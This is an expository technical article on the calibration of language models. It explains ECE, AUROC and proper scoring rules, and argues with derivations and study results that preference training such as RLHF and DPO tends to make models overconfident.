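# Limits of preference-based training for language model calibration

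## Calibration, preference training and the argument against it

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first pre-train a base model on a vast body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely by asking judges which of two answers is better and training the model towards the ones they choose. Models are often overconfident after post-training. Some researchers suspect this is unavoidable because preferences are the wrong kind of data for teaching a model reliable confidence.

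Published calibration figures for the newest commercial models are scarce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include them.

### Measuring calibration

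Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the answers it gives with confidence p have probability p of being right. This describes a set of answers, not any single one. It also depends on which questions are in the set, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and gets 90% of history questions right but only 70% of tax questions. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but overconfident on tax questions alone and underconfident on history questions alone.

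Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take 100 answers and three bins.

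| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30% | 7 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 60% | 15 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.115, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show that this model is slightly underconfident in its low bin and clearly overconfident in its high one. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

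A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, a model that puts 25% on each option of every four-option question. It guesses at random and is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. It lacks both accuracy and discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 25% model scores 0.5, which is chance level. The model in the table scores about 0.71, if every answer has its bin's average confidence. Raising all its confidences by the same amount would make the overconfidence worse without changing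 its AUROC, so a model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated.

### Where confidence shows

Measuring calibration requires a number for the model's confidence, and there is more than one way to get it. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer when generating it. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of a single letter, and for a longer answer it is the product of the probabilities of successive tokens. Longer answers complicate the measure because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues handle this by sampling 50 responses to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

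Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or numbers when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". The model's behaviour also shows how confident it is, as when it hedges or abstains from answering. These signals need not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and behaviour. Token probabilities are useful to researchers and in software that can read them.

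### Why pre-training tends to calibrate

A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster reports its true probability. The Brier score is an easy one to work with. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, square the difference between forecast and outcome, and average over the answers; lower is better. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

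q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap before it is zero only at p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the report is honest. If q is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, reporting 70% gives an average of 0.42 while reporting 100% still gives 0.30, so the score rewards exaggeration.

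The Brier score also registers discrimination, which ECE ignores. Here are the 100 answers again, alongside two ways of replacing their confidences.

| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table (30%, 60%, 95%) | 0.115 | 0.71 | 0.215 |
| Overall accuracy for every answer (62%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Each bin's own accuracy (35%, 50%, 80%) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.201 |

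The flat 62% has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score of the three. The last row shows recalibration, which uses answers already marked right or wrong to map a model's raw confidence to a corrected one.

Pre-training uses another proper rule, log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Only the true distribution minimises the expected loss, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies the same reasoning to each token, so the model must match the true next-token distribution at every position to get the best score.

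That is not yet an explanation, because no model gets close to the true distribution of text. Short of that ideal, optimizing a proper loss can even make a model less calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a very simple model, logistic regression, is fitted to two overlapping classes. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but fitting moves the model off that forecast because doing so lowers the log loss. The paper also shows that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no after-the-fact adjustment of its confidences would lower a strictly proper loss. Large networks with enough data plausibly come near this condition, since a few extra layers could represent any simple adjustment and training would already have found it.

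Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to whole answers. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer whenever it is 70% confident. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, and long training should find such a simple improvement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar result for a weaker notion of calibration. They scale all of a model's higher probabilities by a common factor and show that the slope of the loss, where that factor is 1, equals the miscalibration. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

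The mechanism requires that the model can roughly estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, and that the test questions resemble a fair-sized slice of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues call it a conjecture. They fully prove one of its three steps and give partial results for the others. The mechanism applies wherever training uses log loss. They see no reason to expect calibration in models trained on preferences, though they say their theory does not rule it out.

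### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the training sequence called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers and the loss is still log loss.

Next, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have reduced even eight-step ratings to a binary signal before training on them. The result is a list of pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

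From those pairs developers train a reward model, which scores how much a judge would like an answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp r(A) ÷ (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer from the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a difference of 1.1 predicts that the higher-rewarded answer wins about three comparisons in four. Fitting the model is logistic regression on these differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the data determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

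Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is the one from which preference training starts, usually the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for the answer and the reference model's. The penalty for departing from the reference model is β times this divergence. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference model gives each half the time, and A's reward is higher by 1.1. Giving A 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.44 and creates a divergence of 0.37. At β = 1, the penalty cancels most of the gain. At β = 0.1, it cancels less than a tenth, so preferences can move the model much further.

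Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, which re-weights the reference model's answers according to their rewards. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward of an answer through the language model itself, as β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability), plus a constant for the prompt that cancels in any comparison. Lambert shows how substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

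loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) ÷ π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

In the third variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes some or all of the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an answer to the cost of human labels and gives the example of Constitutional AI, where a written list of principles guides the AI's critiques and preferences. The later training steps stay the same. Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI judges is used to train current models. The term "preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and RLAIF.

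### The argument

Log loss and the Brier score both reward honest probabilities, whereas the preference objective has no term for whether an answer is correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call it a "critical open question" whether current alignment methods are fundamentally incompatible with calibration, since RLHF typically optimises "a point estimate of goodness". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats the matter as settled, claiming that RLHF systematically degrades calibration and that the remedy is to replace the preference signal with a proper scoring rule.

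1. Comparisons record what judges like, not what is true.
2. Optimisation sharpens those likings.
3. Training pools judgements from many people and many uses into one distribution.
4. The result is fixed in the model's weights.

Therefore preference training cannot supply calibration suited to each deployment.

The first premise rests on how preference data are made. An answer is chosen only relative to another, and Lambert observes that both may be wrong. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) likewise says that neither DPO nor GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores answers in groups, supplies "an independent truth reference".

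Sharpening is technically called preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues define it as a trained model favouring the preferred answer by a wider margin than the judges did, so that a three-to-one split among people might become near-certainty in the model. They argue that the effect carries over to factual questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the effect to β, which at ordinary settings raises the population's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power.

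That work also finds that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority when people disagree. The formulas above make this hard to avoid, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. If a nurse checking a dose and a novelist who needs a plausible one judge answers to the same prompt, training pools their different preferences into a single score.

Every user of a given model receives the same weights, but uses differ in two ways. First, users ask different questions, as the accountant and the historian do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, fails when miscalibration varies from domain to domain. Second, mistakes are more serious in some uses than in others. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know",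 and deducts t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence exceeds t. This threshold is 50% if an error loses one point and 90% if it loses nine. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if nobody tells the model which threshold applies, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right.

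## Calibration before and after post-training

The first evidence that post-training harms calibration came from the companies that train the models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions. They also had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. They examined RLHF models only briefly, and these looked badly miscalibrated, though adjusting a single temperature removed most of the error.

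OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. It plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, once for the pre-trained model and once for the post-trained one. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. OpenAI did not show which part of post-training was responsible for the increase.

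Models of that period already differed widely in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it was about as confident.

### Base and instruct models compared

Later evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, because their developers often release both the base model and the finished assistant, usually labelled "instruct". In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested both versions of seven models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

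| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

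Accuracy never moved by more than three points, while ECE rose by a factor of 5 to 32. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the instruct version of Gemma-3-4B was about 94% confident on average but answered 30% of the questions correctly. The 27B version was about 96% confident, so its ECE is lower because of higher accuracy, not lower confidence.

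Hu and colleagues looked directly at the Gemma models' confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

Free-form answers show a similar split. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruct models on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters, while many instruct models were overconfident. But base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. Reasoning alone can therefore break calibration, which matters when comparing a base model that answers at once with an assistant that reasons first.

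*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers that each layer of Llama-3.1-8B would give before and after post-training. When both versions gave the same final answer, their intermediate layers barely differed, but the post-trained version was more confident at the final layer, so some of the added confidence came without a change in the underlying decision. When the final answers differed, the two versions diverged sharply at a middle layer.

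### Which stage is responsible?

These results do not yet show that preference training is responsible for the change in calibration. An instruct model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often outcome-based training as well. Outcome-based training is usually reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does not involve a judge's preferences. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all of these together, so their table cannot show the effect of preference training alone.

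The chat format may also worsen calibration. Instruct models normally receive questions wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while base models continue a text. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this on 22,267 trivia questions by counting the wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence. The base version of Mistral-7B gave 63 such answers, while the instruct version gave 1,630 with its chat format and 864 without it.

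Huang and colleagues' counts of confident errors only weakly support their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in these errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Even without it, the instruct models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruct models were significantly worse calibrated, whatever the format, when asked explicitly for their confidence.

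Huang and colleagues examined the training stages separately using Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers released a model after every stage. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model after | Right with ≥95% confidence | Wrong with ≥95% confidence | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
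| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Outcome-based training | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues found that confident errors grew almost fourteenfold after post-training, while confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, so the error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. This change is more informative than the absolute numbers because they define confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. A three-token answer at the 95% threshold therefore has a probability of only 86% as a whole. Their tables are also inconsistent on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

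DPO accounted for 46% of the total increase in confident errors, more than any other stage. But over half of the increase came from stages that don't use preferences, including a quarter from supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss, a proper scoring rule. Huang and colleagues attribute the fine-tuning errors to the way this loss treats a single answer as the only correct one. That can't be the whole explanation, since pre-training does the same with every next token. A likelier explanation is that log loss calibrates a model to its training examples, and fine-tuning uses a small, curated set of good answers to questions that may differ from those in a later test.

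In another series of models, the preference stage seems to harm calibration more. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO on top. The first two were better calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Huang and colleagues tested a closely related series, in which the DPO stage used AI judges' preferences, and measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible first tokens. This spread (entropy) fell from 3.1 to 2.0 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.7 with DPO. In Tülu 3, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop. The effect of a stage evidently depends on its data and settings as well as the type of loss.

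### The same data under three methods

Comparisons of released models don't control for training data, because each stage uses different examples. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) controlled for this by training three copies of the instruct version of Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with GRPO on checkable answers, and one with DPO. On classification tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. On maths and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

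| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

In Xie and colleagues' averages, ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although their abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. They attribute the fall in ECE to better accuracy. This fits the GRPO results, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. For DPO, the accuracy gain explains about two thirds of the fall in ECE.

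Confidence also had little room to rise. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, into ten equal-sized groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 100% in eight groups, although accuracy in those eight ranged from 65% to 98%.

A more serious problem for the argument about preferences is that no one expressed a preference in this experiment. The "chosen" answers were the correct ones used in supervised fine-tuning, and the "rejected" answers were wrong labels picked at random or, for maths and trivia, empty strings. The experiment therefore tests the DPO loss on pairs whose chosen answer is already correct. Log loss repaired calibration with the same examples and DPO did not, which gives some support to the view that the DPO loss is itself a problem. The experiment provides no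 evidence on how human or AI judges further affect calibration.

However, the content of the preference pairs matters. *LoVeC* (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state its confidence in long answers, on pairs that GPT-4o had labelled by checking facts. The DPO version was better calibrated than the original model and a supervised fine-tuned version, which were both severely overconfident. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence. But *LoVeC* does show that DPO doesn't always make a model overconfident.

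### Overconfidence without preferences

If preferences were the main cause of miscalibration, outcome-based training should not harm calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compared GRPO, an outcome-based method, with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models, using two commonsense quizzes and two tests of whether a prompt is safe. For the 8B model on CommonsenseQA, one of the quizzes, ECE was 0.168 before either method, 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 after GRPO.

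In Yaldiz and colleagues' results, outcome-based training preserved overconfidence the models already had, although they describe it as producing extremely overconfident models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell at least slightly in all twelve combinations of model and test, largely because accuracy rose. Most confidences stayed close to 100%.

Two further experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues explain why they stayed there. The first sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. In 95% to nearly 100% of those answers, the final choice had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers a model already produces, and here almost none of them had a less certain final choice. The second experiment replaced the reasoning before a final choice with reasoning that led to a different option. The models switched to the new option in at least 92%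 of cases, again with probabilities close to 1. The probability of the final choice therefore reflected how clearly the preceding text pointed to an option, and was a poor indicator of whether that option was correct.

Yaldiz and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuning models to give the label directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the difference in calibration between them may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training objective.

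In other experiments, outcome-based training did add overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models working on maths problems started with an ECE above 0.3 and became more overconfident during training. Results from the last stage of Tülu 3 also suggest this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was miscalibrated both before and after outcome-based training, and concluded that rewarding correct answers is not enough to change the confidence a model reports.

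Neither a preference score nor a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer depends on how confident the model was. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported correct answer. A model can therefore become overconfident without preference training, and replacing preference judgments with an answer key does not by itself solve the problem.

Even the ranking of training methods depends on when researchers measure a model's confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems using supervised fine-tuning, outcome-based reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

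Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Its confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.320, compared with 0.594 for the original model and 0.644 for the distilled one. After the reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the most useful for choosing answers. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. During the reasoning, the supervised model's confidence was the best guide to which attempts to abandon early.

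These results concern discrimination, not calibration. Li and colleagues' confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, so it doesn't give a percentage to compare with accuracy. They also did not train a version of the model on preferences. But their results are a reason for caution about studies that rank training methods by confidence measured at a single point.

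### Signals that survive

When post-training makes a model's token probabilities less calibrated, the probabilities it states in its answers may not be affected. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five RLHF models. They sampled ten responses from each model and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate of the model's probability for it. Then they asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was correct. In a variant, they asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the one the model rated most probable. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the ECEs were as follows:

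| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was often much better calibrated than confidence estimated from sampled answers, in many cases halving the error. How the models were asked mattered a great deal. With one guess, both Claude models' stated confidence was less well calibrated on SciQ than the estimates from their sampled answers. Most of the improvement came from making the models consider alternatives. On the easier TriviaQA, a single guess was enough to cut ChatGPT's error from 0.140 to 0.068. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4's error was still 0.198 with four guesses, down from 0.445.

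Tian and colleagues show that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the 70B Llama model's token probabilities. Their results suggest that RLHF models still had usable information about their own reliability that their answer probabilities no longer reflected. They did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so their results can't show whether preference training improved the calibration of stated confidence or harmed it less than it harmed that of token probabilities.

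Some released models also keep reasonable token probabilities. Luo and colleagues, working mainly with multiple-choice questions, measured an ECE of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, against 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B. But Llama is not well calibrated on all tasks. Hu and colleagues found that its instruct version had an ECE of 19.8% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 32.0% on GPQA.

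Xie and colleagues' tests of released models include a stronger exception. The open-weight model GLM-4-9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on four classification tasks, about as low as that of many base models. When it judged its own answers to trivia questions, its ECE was 0.315. Post-training can thus appear to have barely changed a model's calibration or to have left it badly overconfident, depending on the questions and how researchers measure its confidence.

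### Current commercial models

Since GPT-4, developers have largely stopped publishing calibration figures from before and after post-training, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that their review of recent releases may have missed isolated cases.

Outside researchers have mostly measured calibration in older or smaller commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Because the scores within each of these groups are identical, they cannot be used to rank the answers.

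*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) includes the two small GPT-5 models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Their ECEs were 0.329 and 0.270 when they labelled texts for humour and stated their confidence, and 0.624 and 0.446 on a task about the emotional tone of texts. People often disagree about such labels, so some of the error may reflect uncertainty about the right answer. The study also measured only the finished models. Outsiders can't determine how much of the error post-training caused without the corresponding base models, which OpenAI has not released.

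## Why a preference is not a probability

We can't determine how much overconfidence comes from preferences by comparing released models, but the preference objective is simple enough to solve exactly. The solution shows what model training would produce if it ran to convergence, and under what conditions that model would be calibrated.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Preference training maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Written as a sum over all possible answers y to one prompt, that is

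Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

To find the best π, define a new distribution that re-weights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the π_ref terms in the sum cancel, leaving

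β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the optimum is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

With two answers, Z cancels from the odds:

π(A) ÷ π(B) = [π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

Let p be the share of judges who prefer A. Developers fit the reward model with log loss, so with enough data it predicts that share correctly, and the Bradley-Terry formula makes exp(r(A) − r(B)) equal to p ÷ (1 − p). Hence

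new odds = reference odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive an equivalent formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the 4 to 1 odds among people become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in the trained model, which gives A 99.9999% of the time.

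The same arithmetic applies to a factual belief. Suppose each question in a set has two candidate answers, exactly one of them right. The reference model gives the more probable answer, A, a probability of 70%, and A is right 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Judges prefer A by 60 to 40, whether or not it is right. Training multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by 1.5¹⁰, about 58, which raises the model's confidence in A to 99.3%. A is still the more probable answer to every question, so accuracy stays at 70%, but ECE rises from zero to 0.29.

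The table shows the probability of A after training for several values of β.

| β | A starts at 50%, 80% of judges prefer it | A starts at 70%, 60% prefer it | A starts at 70%, 50% prefer it | A starts at 70%, 40% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77.8% | 70% | 60.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 84.0% | 70% | 50.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 94.7% | 70% | 23.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.3% | 70% | 3.9% |

The last column is the worst case for the factual questions. At β = 0.1 the model switches to B with 96% confidence but is right 30% of the time.

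Preference training doesn't have to damage calibration. When judges are evenly split between answers A and B, training preserves the reference model's calibration at any β. Preferences about style can also be harmless. If the reference model would phrase A and B in the same mix of styles, a preference for politeness raises the probability of the polite versions of both answers by the same factor, so the odds between A and B don't change.

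Sharpening could even help. Suppose that on every question 60% of judges prefer the right answer, whichever answer the model favours. The same tenth power then makes the model right every time, with an average confidence of 98%. Sharpening is harmful in the second example because the judges' preference there is unrelated to which answers are right.

Better reward modelling doesn't prevent the sharpening. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that it persists even with an oracle reward model, which represents human preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. With the usual KL penalty, the model can still come close to this extreme, a failure the paper calls preference collapse.

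### When the result would be a justified belief

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio of new evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. In preference training, the reference model supplies the prior and exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β) takes the place of the likelihood ratio.

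The trained model is calibrated only if the reward difference divided by β equals the log likelihood ratio for truth, so its output is not necessarily a justified belief about facts. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence about desired behaviour, and warn that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

A simple case shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose each judge independently picks the true answer 60% of the time. A single vote for A multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a 70% belief should rise to 77.8%, the figure in the table for β = 1. If ten judges split six to four in favour of A, four votes on each side cancel and the other two multiply the odds by 1.5², so the belief should rise to 84%. Training at β = 0.1 instead multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, as if all ten judges had voted for A.

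With a hundred independent judges, a 60 to 40 split would multiply the odds in favor of A by 1.5²⁰, and near-certainty would be justified. But if the judges had all read the same misleading article, their votes might provide little more evidence than a single vote. In both cases, comparison data would show that 60% preferred A but not how reliable or independent the judges were, so a developer couldn't determine from the data which β would make the reward match the evidence.

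Bradley-Terry training can move a model away from true probabilities even when the judge never lies. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, with twelve possible outcomes. They ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave them the exact frequency of every outcome. They trained a small Qwen model to predict these frequencies accurately, then trained it further on comparisons in which the judge saw the actual outcome and chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it.

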